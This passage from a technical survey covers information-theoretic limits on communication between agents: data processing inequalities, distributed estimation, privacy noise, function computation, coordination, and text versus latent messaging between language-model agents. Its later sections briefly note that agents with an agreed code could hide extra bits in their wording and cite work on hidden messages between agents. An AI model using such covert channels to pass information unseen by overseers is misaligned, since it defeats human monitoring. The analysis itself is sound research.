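He suspects that constraints of this kind always involve averages of independent errors. The chain with halving error rates is a counterexample, because the feature that becomes stable there is the digit itself.

In a comment on the post, one reader objects that the theorem is close to a tautology, because the probabilities for M₀ given the current message are always a sufficient summary and the theorem adds only that they eventually settle down. The reader also points out that the proof covers exact equality but not slow convergence, and that the theorem gives no general method for finding quantities such as temperature or pressure. A further objection is that M₀ stays fixed. The theorem identifies what distant messages can reveal about one source, which is not obviously the same as what someone near that source should remember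 to predict many distant things.

The theorem also doesn't specify how quickly information is lost. If each link flips one digit in a thousand, the information delivered approaches zero as the chain grows, but 100 links still deliver about 0.56 bit. For a chain of known length, the contraction coefficient is more informative.

### Many machines, few bits

Suppose m machines each hold a noisy sample that depends on an unknown quantity V, and each may send b bits to an estimator of V. Message size alone would allow the estimator to receive up to mb bits of information about V, but noise in the samples makes the true limit much lower.

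For machine j, let Xⱼ be the sample and Πⱼ the message, so that V → Xⱼ → Πⱼ is a Markov chain. The noisy step comes first here, so the SDPI applies to the reversed chain, Πⱼ → Xⱼ → V. Let β be the contraction coefficient of the step from the sample back to V, given how the samples are actually distributed. Then

I(V;Πⱼ) ≤ β I(Xⱼ;Πⱼ) ≤ βb.

If the samples are independent given V and no machine sees another's message, the messages together give no more information about V than the sum of what each gives alone, which is at most βmb bits.

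For example, let V be a fair binary digit, and let each machine's sample agree with it 55% of the time. Then β is 0.1², or 0.01. By Fano's inequality, a guess that is wrong at most 10% of the time needs about 0.53 bit of information about V, so the machines must send at least 54 bits in total. The plain data processing inequality would allow a single one-bit message. A simple majority vote needs about 160 machines that send one bit each.

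Adding up the contributions no longer works when machines reply to one another, since a message may then depend on everyone's data. *Optimality guarantees for distributed statistical estimation* (2014) derived upper and lower bounds, within logarithmic factors of each other, for several such problems. In *Communication Lower Bounds for Statistical Estimation Problems*, Braverman, Garg and colleagues (2015) proved a distributed SDPI that holds for any number of rounds. It requires the two possible distributions of a sample to be within a constant factor of each other at every value.

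Their proof changes one machine at a time. Suppose every machine's sample comes from the distribution for V = 0, except that machine i's may come from the distribution for V = 1. The other machines then count as part of machine i's communication procedure, so the ordinary SDPI limits how much the change can affect the transcript. The probability of a transcript is a product of factors, one for each machine, as in the earlier conversation between two components. Braverman and colleagues use this to show that the effect of changing every sample at once is at most a constant times the sum of the separate effects. A reliable answer therefore takes at least a constant times 1/β bits in total, however the machines communicate.

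They apply the result to estimating an average with d coordinates, of which at most k are non-zero. Each machine has n samples with noise of standard deviation σ. If the machines send b bits each on average, the mean squared error is at least of the order of

min{ σ²k/n, max( σ²dk/(nmb), σ²k/(nm) ) }.

One machine can reach roughly the first value, σ²k/n, with its own samples. The last, σ²k/(nm), is the best achievable with unlimited communication. Between the two, halving the error takes twice as many bits, and the best error requires b to be of the order of d. With a million coordinates and only ten non-zero, each machine must therefore send on the order of a million bits to reach the best error, although a few hundred would be enough to record the answer. The machines do not know in advance which coordinates are non-zero, so they have to spread their messages over all of them. Known methods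 come within a factor of about log d of the limit.

If most coordinates may be non-zero, Braverman and colleagues show that one round of messages is enough to match the limit up to a constant. When the average is no larger than the noise, each machine can report whether its reading is positive or negative, and the proportion of positive readings gives an estimate of the average. For larger averages, a few machines send rough values and the rest send randomly rounded fractional parts.

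Other problems divide the measurements, instead of the samples, among several agents. For example, one hospital department may hold blood tests and another scans for the same patients, so neither alone can calculate how the two are correlated. In *Fundamental Limits of Distributed Covariance Matrix Estimation*, Rahmani, Yassaee and Aref (2025) study how many bits such agents must send to a server for it to estimate every variance and correlation.

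Their main tool is a conditional SDPI, for channels whose noise depends on an outside state. An ordinary coefficient must hold even in the most favourable state, so it can fail to give a useful bound. For example, a link that works perfectly one day in ten and delivers only noise on the other days has a worst-case coefficient of 1. But if the sender can't tell which days are good, only a tenth of the information gets through on average. The conditional coefficient measures this average contraction.

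Two agents who observe d₁ and d₂ measurements, with d = d₁ + d₂, need on the order of d/τ² samples to estimate the matrix with an error of at most τ, and agent k must send on the order of d·dₖ/τ² bits. The error is the largest one along any direction. With 50 measurements each and τ = 0.1, the agents need about 10,000 samples and 500,000 bits each, up to constant factors, or one bit per measurement per sample. Collecting more samples does not reduce the number of bits required. Rahmani and colleagues give a scheme that matches both limits up to logarithmic factors, and they show that agents who can respond to each other's messages need fewer bits in total.

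### Noise added for privacy

People sometimes add noise on purpose. Under local differential privacy, each person randomises their own data before anyone else sees it, and no output may be more than e^α times as likely under one true value as under another. A person who gives a yes-or-no answer but flips it with probability δ meets this condition when (1 − δ)/δ ≤ e^α. The link with 11% errors would meet it with α of about 2.1.

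The contraction coefficient η limits how much information survives this protection. At α = 0.1, people have to flip their answers about 47.5% of the time, so η is only 0.0025 and each report retains at most 0.25% of what the true answer reveals about anything else. For small α, η is close to α²/4. This is consistent with a known effect of privacy, which reduces the effective number of samples from n to about α²n, as *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2026) describes.

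The contraction coefficient can also distinguish between mechanisms that fail the privacy condition for every finite α. Announcing a card that you do not hold is one such mechanism, because you can never name the card you hold. By the privacy condition, the announcement is no more private than showing the card. Grosse and colleagues use an equivalent example to argue for a measure that can tell the two apart. The contraction coefficient does this, since it is 1/3 for the announcement and 1 for showing the card.

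## What agents can compute or coordinate with limited communication

Agents that hold different data often need only a function of it, such as a total, an average or a yes-or-no verdict, which can take far fewer bits to learn than the data itself. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Distributed Function Computation* (Xu and Raginsky, 2015) gives lower bounds on the time agents need to learn a function over noisy links. Each agent starts with its own observation, and all of them must learn the same function of all the observations. In each round, an agent chooses what to send based on its observation and everything it has received so far, so the bounds apply to every protocol, including those in which agents ask one another questions.

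The method compares the information a good answer requires with the most the links could deliver in T rounds. No protocol can produce a good answer in fewer rounds than the links need to deliver that much information.

### The information a good answer requires

For a given agent and cut, let W_near be the observations on the agent's side of the cut (the near side) and W_far the observations on the other side (the far side). Let Z be the correct value of the function and Ẑ the agent's answer. The answer must be within a tolerance ε of Z with probability at least 1 − δ.

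The quantity to bound is I(Z;Ẑ|W_near), the information that the answer contains about the correct value beyond what the near side knew at the start. How large it must be depends on how well the near side could have guessed. Xu and Raginsky measure this with the small ball probability L, which is the chance that the best possible guess is right when the guesser has all the near side's data and none of the far side's. The name comes from numerical problems, where the best guess is the centre of the small interval, or ball, that is most likely to contain Z. If E[L] is the average of L over the near side's possible data, then for δ up to 1/2

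I(Z;Ẑ|W_near) ≥ (1−δ) log₂(1/E[L]) − h(δ).

The proof compares the real network with an imaginary one in which the agent draws its answer at random, using only the near side's data. The answer is right with probability at least 1 − δ in the real network and at most E[L] in the imaginary one. The relative entropy between the two situations is exactly I(Z;Ẑ|W_near). Because checking the answer is a yes-or-no test, this relative entropy must be large enough to account for the difference in success rates, which gives the formula.

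Suppose two agents each hold one fair bit and both want the xor. Someone who knows only one bit can do no better than guess, so E[L] is 1/2, and being wrong at most 1% of the time requires at least 0.99 − 0.08 = 0.91 bit of information.

If the agents want to know whether both bits are 1, the requirement falls to 0.33 bit. An agent with a 0 already knows the answer, and an agent with a 1 has an even chance of guessing it, so E[L] is 3/4. The 0.33 figure is somewhat too low. As δ approaches zero, the formula gives 0.415 bit, but the true average is 0.5, since an agent needs a full bit whenever it holds a 1, which is half the time. The formula gives a lower value because it averages L before taking the logarithm.

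### The information the links can deliver

The first limit is the cutset bound, which holds whatever function the agents compute:

I(Z;Ẑ|W_near) ≤ T × C,

where C is the capacity of the links that lead from the far side to the near side.

The second limit comes from the strong data processing inequality. Let η be the contraction coefficient of all the links into the agent taken together, and let H be the entropy of W_far for someone who knows W_near. By the argument used earlier for noisy networks, an agent with K bits of information about the far side before a round has at most (1−η)K + ηH afterwards. Starting from zero and applying this rule T times gives

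I(Z;Ẑ|W_near) ≤ (1 − (1−η)^T) H.

The cutset limit rises by the same amount every round, while the SDPI limit rises by less each round because a round can close only part of the remaining gap.

### Two agents and an xor

Suppose the two agents each hold one fair bit and exchange messages over a pair of links, one in each direction, that flip each digit with probability 0.11. Each link has a capacity of about 0.5 bit per round and an η of 0.608. Since H is 1 bit, the SDPI limit after T rounds is 1 − 0.392^T bits.

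| Rounds | Cutset limit (bits) | SDPI limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.608 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.940 |
| 11 | 5.50 | 0.999967 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 0.999987 |

For a 1% chance of error, each agent needs 0.91 bit of information. This takes at least 2 rounds by the cutset bound and at least 3 by the SDPI bound. For a one-in-a-million chance of error, each agent needs 0.999978 bit. The cutset bound still gives a minimum of 2 rounds, but the SDPI bound gives 12.

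The change barely affects the cutset bound because moving from high reliability to near-certainty requires little additional information. An agent that is right 99% of the time already has 0.91 of the single bit available, and no standard of reliability can require more than 1 bit. The SDPI bound depends on the remaining uncertainty. Each round leaves at least 39% of it, so every tenfold reduction in the error takes a little over two more rounds.

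Sending each bit repeatedly shows why the extra rounds are necessary. If each agent sends its bit twice, both copies arrive flipped 1.2% of the time, and the other agent cannot detect the error. Only more repetitions make such errors rarer. With a majority vote over the repeated copies, the agents reach 1% error in 7 rounds and one-in-a-million error in 25. Both round counts are roughly twice the SDPI bound, and Xu and Raginsky prove that the time this scheme needs is within a factor of 2 of the bound as the permitted error approaches zero.

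This is consistent with Shannon's theorem, which guarantees tiny error rates close to capacity only for long blocks of data. Suppose each agent holds 1,000 fair bits and wants all 1,000 xors, with at most a 1% chance of any mistake. The cutset bound is now 1,980 rounds and the SDPI bound is 5. The cutset bound grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the SDPI bound grows only with its logarithm. Both bounds always hold, so the larger one is more informative. That is usually the cutset bound for large tasks and the SDPI bound for small tasks that require high reliability.

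### Earlier bounds and rare failures

In *Information theoretic bounds for distributed computation over networks of point-to-point channels* (2010), Ayaso, Shah and Dahleh derived a lower bound on the time any algorithm needs to bring the mean squared error of its estimates close to zero. In their results, the cutset capacity, adjusted for the size of the network, limits how fast that error can shrink.

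Como and Dahleh (2009), in *Lower bounds on the estimation error in problems of distributed computation*, showed that with noisy links the fastest possible rate is in general strictly slower than this, because links occasionally perform much worse than usual. These episodes become extremely rare over time, but they cause errors so large that they still determine the average.

For example, suppose an agent must learn a number between 0 and 1 over a link that delivers each binary digit with probability 1/2 and otherwise delivers nothing. A sender who knows which digits arrived can send the number's binary digits in order, repeating each until it arrives, and each arrival divides the squared error by 4. Because the number of arrivals varies, the mean squared error falls by a factor of only 1.6 per round, compared with an average factor of 2 if exactly half the digits always arrived. After 20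 rounds, it is about 87 times what it would be with exactly 10 arrivals. The xor needs extra rounds for the same reason, since a short run of flips can make any scheme for sending a single bit fail.

### How the cost depends on the function

The small ball probability makes it possible to compare different functions on the same network. Xu and Raginsky consider a dumbbell, which consists of two groups of agents with links between all the members of each group. Only one agent in each group, the gateway, has links to the other group. Suppose each group has 100 agents, every agent holds a fair bit, and every link flips digits with probability 0.11. For a 1% chance of error, the cut between the groups gives these limits:

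| What every agent must learn | Best guess without the other group | Bits required | Minimum rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The xor of all 200 bits | right 1 time in 2 | 0.91 | 2 |
| How many of the 200 bits are 1 | right 1 time in 12.6 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Every agent's bit | right 1 time in 2¹⁰⁰ | 98.9 | 198 |

Each group has 100 bits of data in all three cases, but only the last task requires nearly all of it to cross. Sending the number of ones takes few bits because that number is usually close to the middle of its range. Doubling the number of agents adds about half a bit to the amount that must cross.

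To count the ones, Xu and Raginsky use a scheme from Robert Gallager in which each gateway first finds the total for its own group. The gateways then exchange these totals with an error-correcting code and broadcast what they have learned. The scheme takes time proportional to the logarithm of the number of agents, so the lower bound has the right order of growth.

For measurements on a continuous scale, the bound depends on the tolerance ε. Suppose two agents each have a number from the standard normal distribution and want the sum, again over links with 11% errors and with a 1% chance of failure. They need at least 14 rounds to get within 0.01 of the sum and at least 21 to get within 0.001. Each extra decimal place adds between six and seven rounds to this minimum. The SDPI limit does not help here because the entropy H of a continuous quantity is infinite.

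Earlier methods give smaller lower bounds on the number of rounds. Como and Dahleh's technique, as Xu and Raginsky apply it to sums of normal variables, gives 10 rounds for the first case instead of 14. The bound of Ayaso and colleagues stops growing as the required accuracy increases. If the two measurements are equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 17, it never exceeds 4 rounds on this link, although an exact answer would take infinitely long.

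The new bounds also leave gaps. For computing averages over networks of erasure links, one known algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of log(1/ε), while the lower bound grows only as log(1/ε). Xu and Raginsky note that simulating an error-free network on top of the noisy one can achieve logarithmic time.

### Spreading the answer within a group

A bound from a single cut counts the time needed for enough information to reach the near side as a whole. It leaves out the time needed to pass that information among the agents there, because it treats them as one machine.

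Suppose eleven agents stand in a row, each with a fair bit, and all of them must learn the xor of the eleven bits. Neighbours exchange messages over links that flip 11% of the bits sent. For a 1% chance of error, no single cut gives a lower bound of more than 3 rounds. But the first agent's bit must cross ten links to reach the last agent, which takes at least ten rounds even without noise.

To capture this delay, Xu and Raginsky use a sequence of cuts. They sort the agents into layers according to their distance from one chosen agent, so that each layer exchanges messages only with the layers next to it. They then treat each layer as one large agent, which turns the network into a row. Information from the first layer has to cross every cut in turn. Each crossing takes a round, and the SDPI applies again at each one. With n layers, one consequence is

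T ≥ (bits required)/C + n − 2,

where C is now the capacity of the links out of the first layer. For the eleven agents, this gives 0.91/0.5 + 9, or at least 11 rounds.

Noise can slow information to less than one link per round. When the links are very noisy and the row is long, Xu and Raginsky prove that the minimum number of rounds is proportional to the number of layers divided by a contraction coefficient. If 500 agents are in a row and each link flips 30% of digits, they need at least 847 rounds to learn the xor with 1% error. They would need 499 rounds if the links were error-free.

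The diameter d of a network is the number of links on the shortest route between the two nodes that are farthest apart. Any network with links in both directions can be divided into d + 1 layers, so the minimum time grows at least in proportion to d. The correction for noise becomes weaker when the layers are wide, because many parallel links into a layer can together deliver a digit almost without loss. Sorting agents by distance is therefore not always the best choice. In a tree, Xu and Raginsky get a tighter limit by following one of the longest paths and grouping each side branch with the point where it joins the path.

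In the dumbbell, a second cut separates the receiving group's gateway from the group's other members. This cut raises the minimum time for counting the ones from 8 rounds to 9, because the other members cannot learn anything about the far group until at least one round after their gateway does.

### Coordinating an action with a distant event

Agents may also need to coordinate their actions without computing any particular value. Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009), in *Coordination Capacity*, ask which patterns of joint action a network allows. In their simplest case, one agent observes a series of independent random events, X₁ to Xₙ, and sends a message to a second agent, which chooses actions Y₁ to Yₙ. The goal is for each combination of event and action to occur with a desired frequency.

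If the message has R bits per action, the agents can achieve a pattern exactly when R is at least the pattern's mutual information, I(X;Y). For example, matching a fair bit 89% of the time requires about 0.5 bit per action.

The data processing inequality shows that the message cannot be shorter. The events, the message and the actions form a Markov chain, so the actions contain at most nR bits of information about the events. Because the events are independent, this information is at least the sum of the information that each action contains about its own event. That sum is at least n times I(X;Y) for the overall pattern, so R must be at least I(X;Y).

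Half a bit per action is enough because the agents can agree beforehand on a long list of random action sequences. For a given series of n fair bits, a random sequence matches at least 89% of them with probability roughly 2^(−n/2). A list with slightly more than 2^(n/2) sequences will therefore almost certainly contain a good match, and the first agent needs only about n/2 bits to identify it. The more obvious plan of sending every second bit and letting the other agent guess the rest also uses half a bit per action, but matches only 75% of the time.

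The scheme works only because the first agent sees the whole series before it sends anything. An agent that must report each event as it happens cannot search a list for the best match, so it may need more than 0.5 bit per action.

When there are many tasks, two agents need much less communication to choose different tasks than to choose the same one. Suppose the first agent is randomly assigned one of k tasks, and the second must take a different one, with each remaining task equally likely. This requires log₂(k/(k−1)) bits of communication per assignment, which is 1 bit for two tasks, 0.15 bit for ten and 0.014 bit for a hundred. With a hundred tasks, the second agent would avoid a clash 99% of the time by choosing at random without any message, so very little information is enough to prevent the remaining clashes.

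### Dividing three tasks among three agents

With more agents, the amount of communication needed depends on who can talk to whom. Suppose there are three tasks, and agents X, Y and Z must each take a different one. X's task is assigned at random, and all six possible assignments should occur equally often.

If X sends a message to Y, which then sends one to Z, the first link needs log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits per assignment, and the second needs 0.585. Cuff and colleagues show that the cutset bound is exact for this arrangement. The cut around X requires I(X;Y,Z) bits and the cut around Z requires I(X;Z). Both limits can be reached by choosing Z's task first and then choosing Y's to fit. Z needs only enough information to avoid X's task, because Y can work around Z's.

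If Y's task is also assigned at random, Z must take the one task left over, so the problem becomes a computation rather than a choice. The first link then needs only 1 bit, since Y already knows that X has one of the other two tasks. The second link needs 1.585 bits because Z must learn which of the three tasks is left.

If X instead sends separate messages to Y and Z, the minimum communication needed is unknown. One approach gives Y and Z default tasks, and X tells either agent to switch to the third task if X has been assigned that agent's default. Each message then takes 0.918 bit, and the agents rotate the defaults to make all six assignments equally common. Cuff and colleagues reduce this to 0.891 bit per message by first sending both agents about 0.04 bit of information about X's task and choosing the defaults based on it. This takes 1.78 bits in total, while the cutset bound requires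 only 1.585. The bound treats Y and Z as one agent with a single copy of every message, so it may leave out the communication needed to keep them coordinated with each other.

A message can be useful even to an agent whose action is independent of the event. Suppose the xor of Y's and Z's actions must always equal X's fair bit, while each action alone looks like an independent coin toss. The two messages must total 1 bit per action, split in any proportion. Each bit sent to Z reduces what Y needs by one bit, even though Z's actions alone reveal nothing about X.

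### What shared randomness can do

Agents can also coordinate using shared random digits, such as a list they received in advance or the output of a random number generator seeded with the same time stamp. If every agent is free to choose its own action, they can use this shared randomness to produce any joint pattern of actions without any messages. For example, two guards with the same list can always patrol opposite ends of a building, on a schedule that no outsider can predict.

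Shared random digits are not enough to coordinate agents when one of the actions depends on an outside event. The digits are independent of the event, so an agent that has only the digits has no information about it. If the event is a fair bit that one agent sees, another agent that receives no message will match it half the time on average, however many random digits they share.

Shared randomness also cannot reduce the 0.5 bit that an 89% match requires. If a scheme uses shared random digits, at least one value of those digits must do as well as the average over all values, so the agents could agree on that value in advance and do without the randomness. Cuff and colleagues prove that shared randomness never reduces the communication required when only the frequencies of the combinations matter.

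A prior agreement can still connect two agents that receive different amounts of information. Suppose Y gets a message about X while Z gets none. Z's actions must be independent of X, but they can still be related to Y's, since Y knows what Z plans to do. The required rate is then I(X;Y|Z). The more closely Y follows Z, the less room it has to respond to X. For normally distributed actions and a message of R bits, the correlations must satisfy

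ρ²(X,Y)/(1 − 2^(−2R)) + ρ²(Y,Z) ≤ 1.

At 0.5 bit per action, Y can have a correlation of 0.71 with X if it doesn't depend on Z. If Y has a correlation of 0.8 with Z, its correlation with X is at most 0.42.

Shared randomness does reduce the communication agents need when their actions must also be unpredictable. Agents following a fixed list can produce the right frequencies, but an opponent who looks for patterns could predict their actions. Cuff and colleagues therefore define strong coordination, in which no statistical test can reliably distinguish the whole series of events and actions from independent draws from the desired joint distribution.

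Without shared random digits, the message must supply common randomness as well as information about X. The required rate is Wyner's common information, the smallest value of I(X,Y;U) over all random variables U that make X and Y independent once U is known. If X is a fair bit and Y must match it 89% of the time, this rate is about 0.86 bit per action. If the agents share at least 0.5 random bit per action, the message needs only 0.5 bit per action.

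Shared randomness saves more communication in task assignment. With ten tasks, strong coordination takes 1.85 bits per assignment without shared randomness. One method is to divide the tasks at random into two halves and let the second agent choose privately from the half that doesn't contain X's task. If the agents share at least 3.17 random bits per assignment, the message needs only 0.15 bit.

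If no agent's task is randomly assigned from outside, the agents can coordinate using shared random bits without sending any messages. Three agents that must choose different tasks at random need about 4.75 shared random bits per assignment when the number of tasks is large. They use these bits to divide the tasks into three equal groups, one for each agent, and each agent then privately picks a task at random from its own group.

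## How much a message between language models can carry

Language-model agents usually exchange information as text, written in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A text message therefore acts like an error-free link with a known number of symbols. A vocabulary of V tokens gives Vᴷ possible messages of K tokens, so each can carry at most K log₂ V bits. For 64 tokens and a vocabulary of about 150,000, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate a ceiling of about 1,100 bits in *StateBridge*.

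They derive it from the data processing inequality. Let S be the sender's internal state and T the tokens it writes. The receiver converts each token into a vector before doing anything else with it. If E stands for these vectors, which depend only on the tokens, then

I(S;E) ≤ I(S;T) ≤ H(T) ≤ K log₂ V.

If the sender can also choose the message's length, up to 64 tokens, the limit barely rises, because full-length messages outnumber all shorter ones by about 150,000 to 1. Like any limit based on message size, it holds regardless of what the receiver already knows. A thousand tokens can carry about 17,200 bits, or roughly 2 kilobytes.

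### From the ceiling to the task

Ordinary messages carry much less than this ceiling. To reach it, a sender would have to use every sequence of tokens equally often, and nearly all of them are gibberish. In fluent text, grammar and context make most tokens easy to predict. Suppose a reader who knows the subject gives the likeliest next token a probability of 90% and divides the other 10% evenly among 100 alternatives. The entropy is then 1.13 bits per token, or about 73 bits for a 64-token message. Liu (2026) notes in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of how language-model agents communicate, that politeness, hedging and reformulation take up space in many messages.

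Some of a message's entropy has nothing to do with the sender's data, D:

H(T) = I(D;T) + H(T|D).

The last term is the randomness of the wording, which arises because language models usually pick each token at random from several likely candidates. Suppose one of four hospital wards is full, each equally likely, and a model uses 64 tokens to report which one it is. For each ward, the model picks at random from 1,024 equally likely wordings. The receiver only needs to know whether ward A is full.

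| What the figure measures | Bits |
|---|---|
| Ceiling for any 64-token message | 1,100 |
| Entropy of this message | 12 |
| Information about which ward is full | 2 |
| Information about whether ward A is full | 0.81 |
| The same, if the receiver gets the answer wrong one time in ten | 0.41 |

Agents that had agreed on a code could send 10 more bits of data through their choice of wording, or they could abandon fluent language. So only the ceiling is a safe worst-case limit, though it is a poor estimate of what an ordinary message conveys.

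*When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) uses Fano's inequality to derive a minimum message length. If Y is the answer, N the number of possible answers, δ the permitted error rate and κ the most information that one token can supply, the average number of tokens is at least

(H(Y) − h(δ) − δ log₂(N − 1)) / κ.

To identify one of 1,000 equally likely answers with a 1% error rate, a message must carry at least 9.8 bits. With an agreed code, one token would be enough. If each token carries 0.5 bit, the model must write at least about 20 tokens on average.

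### Passing internal states instead of text

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token. The model also keeps a key–value cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again. In latent communication, agents pass hidden states or caches to each other directly. Interlat, the method in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), sends last-layer hidden states through an adapter. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, which feeds each hidden state back into the model in place of a token for up to 80 steps, then passes the whole cache to the next agent.

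The usual argument for these methods is that text loses information. Liu compares the 15 to 17 bits a token can carry with the more than 40,000 bits a hidden state can represent. Zou and colleagues calculate that latent steps can be 236, 377 and 471 times as efficient as text for three sizes of Qwen3.

Both comparisons count possible states. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the general formula m × d × log₂ B for the capacity of m vectors in bits, where d is the effective number of dimensions and B is the number of distinguishable levels in each. The figures from Zou and colleagues correspond to B = 3. The smallest of the three models has 2,560 dimensions, which gives 4,058 bits per vector, or 236 times the 17.2 bits of a token. The ratio would be 149 with two levels, and about 4,760 if every value of a 32-bit number were distinguishable. The advantage therefore depends on how finely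 a receiver can tell hidden states apart, and the calculation uses an assumed value for this, not a measured one.

The storage size of a hidden state is also a poor measure of how much information it carries about the task. A model computes its hidden states from its input, so by the data processing inequality they contain no more information about the answer than the input does. If the sender has only the outcome of one coin toss that the receiver lacks, a 40,000-bit hidden state can give the receiver at most 1 bit of new information.

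In the LatentMAS tests, the sender has no private data. Every agent gets the same question, and the latent steps involve no random choices, so the cache is a fixed function of the question, the agents' instructions and the model. It gives 0 bits about the answer to an ideal observer who already has all three. Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless because the receiver produces the same output as if it had processed the sender's output itself. The transfer saves computation but adds no new facts, so any benefit comes from usable information.

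Experiments with StateBridge, Peng and colleagues' method, directly test whether a message's size matters. The method takes the hidden states for the last 64 tokens of the sender's message, then rotates and rescales them to resemble the vectors that the receiver normally reads. For Qwen3-4B, these states occupy about 2.6 million bits at 16 bits per number. When the researchers replaced them with random noise, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 82.4% to 48.8%. Using 128 hidden states lowered accuracy on all five, which the researchers attribute to fitting one rotation to a more varied set of states.

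### Accuracy and cost

Latent communication may still be worthwhile. Zou and colleagues report that, across nine benchmarks, LatentMAS improved accuracy over text by an average of 2.8% when agents worked in sequence and 4.6% when one agent combined the others' work. It used 70.8% fewer output tokens in the first arrangement and 83.7% fewer in the second, and ran about four times as fast. The savings were more consistent than the accuracy gains. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the sequential version with Qwen3-4B used 607 tokens instead of 3,172, but its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 88.2%.

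Peng and colleagues compared text, LatentMAS and StateBridge on four models. The averages cover five benchmarks for the first two models and eight for the other two.

| Model | Text | LatentMAS | StateBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.9% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| OLMo3-7B-Think | 73.9% | 55.1% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.1% | 76.4% | 81.0% |

LatentMAS did much worse than text on OLMo3, a model from a different family. StateBridge was about 3 to 4 percentage points better than text on every model, but its sender still has to write the message before it can extract the hidden states.

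Liu points out that sending a cache is worthwhile only if the computing time it saves exceeds the time needed for setup, transmission, alignment and insertion into the receiver. A 200-megabyte cache takes 1.6 seconds to cross a link of 1 gigabit per second, but only 0.016 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. On a slow network, writing a short text message may be faster.

### Swapping the messages

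Even a real improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that information passed from the sender to the receiver. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested LatentMAS by giving the receiver a message that the sender had produced for a different problem in the same benchmark. Such a message has the right format and about the right length, but it contains no information about the receiver's problem if the two problems are independent.

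On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the correct message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with no message. A message about another problem raised it by 8.3 points, so only the remaining 6.7 points depended on the content (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 12.5). For Qwen3-8B, the correct message raised accuracy by 10 points and a message about another problem raised it by 8.1, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

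A small overall effect can also be the sum of two larger, opposing ones. On GSM8K, messages lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by only 1 point, because receiving any message of this kind lowered it by 6.2 points and the right content raised it by 5.2. The samples were small, with 60 and 40 problems for the two models on MATH-500 and 100 for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, so the exact split is uncertain.

Specific content does get through in some systems. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports experiments with models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. After training an adapter for each task, the researchers removed, shuffled or replaced hidden messages, and the receiver's answers changed as predicted. Some tasks divided the evidence between agents, so one had facts that the other lacked.

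### One model summarizes, another answers

Many systems use one language model to summarize a long document and another to answer questions from the summary. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) call these models the compressor and the predictor. They treat the compressor as a noisy channel from the document X to the summary Z and try to measure I(X;Z|Q), where Q is the question.

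A language model can calculate the probability p(z|x) that it would write summary z after reading document x. Estimating the mutual information takes three steps:

1. Take N documents and have the compressor write several summaries of each.
2. For each summary, calculate its probability given its own document and given each of the others.
3. Divide the probability for its own document by the average over all N documents, take the logarithm, and average the results over all the summaries.

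In symbols, with every probability also conditioned on the question, the estimate is the average of

log₂ [ p(z|x) / ((1/N) Σ p(z|xₗ)) ].

The sum includes the summary's own document, so the denominator is at least p(z|x)/N and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N. On three of the five datasets, the researchers used 20 documents and 20 summaries of each, which caps the estimate at 4.3 bits. A summary reaches this cap if it could plausibly have come from only one of the 20 documents. A patient's name might be enough to identify the document, even if the summary left out the diagnosis.

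The datasets were:

- LongHealth: 20 fictional patient records of 5,000 to 7,000 words
- FinanceBench: company financial reports
- QASPER: scientific papers
- WildChat: conversations with a chatbot
- FineWeb: web pages

The compressors came from the Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 families and mostly had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The predictors were Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, a Qwen-2.5 model with 72 billion, and GPT-4o. For the first three datasets, another model judged whether the answers were correct. For WildChat and FineWeb, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a reference model gives the correct answer a higher probability.

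Larger compressors wrote better summaries. On LongHealth, compressors with 7 to 8 billion parameters led to answers up to 3.1 times as accurate as those with 1 to 1.5 billion did, and 4 points more accurate than GPT-4o's answers from the full record. The researchers divided the compressors' errors into three groups of similar size: a wrong answer in the summary, no answer at all, and missing details. One record described cancer that had spread to the brain, lungs, liver, heart, lymph nodes, muscles and bone, but the summary reduced several of these sites to "multiple metastases", and no predictor could recover the full list from that phrase.

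### Does the estimate predict accuracy?

He et al. found that estimated information per token rose with accuracy on LongHealth and FinanceBench, and they fitted curves in which the error rate falls exponentially towards a floor. The strongest correlation they report, −0.84, is between mutual information and perplexity on FineWeb, not accuracy, and it accounts for about 71% of the variation in perplexity. Larger compressors do better on both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that the estimate can be used to pick the better of two compressors of the same size.

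Information per token also depends on the length of the summary. Compared with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 compressor, the 7-billion version was 1.6 times as accurate, wrote summaries 4.6 times as concise, and conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token. If these figures describe the same summaries, the total information in each rose by only about 20%, and most of the increase per token came from shorter summaries. The 4.3-bit cap contributes to this, because once the estimate reaches the cap, only a shorter summary can raise the rate. When the researchers asked for three, six or nine sentences, the length changed but accuracy and estimated information barely did. A designer could therefore raise the rate by asking for shorter summaries, even if the answers were no better.

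### Spending on the compressor or the predictor

On LongHealth, replacing the smallest Qwen-2.5 compressor with the 7-billion-parameter version improved accuracy by about 60%. Increasing the predictor from 70 to 405 billion parameters improved accuracy by at most 12% on LongHealth and 1% on FinanceBench. He and colleagues conclude that designers should put more computation into the compressor, which can often run on the user's own computer.

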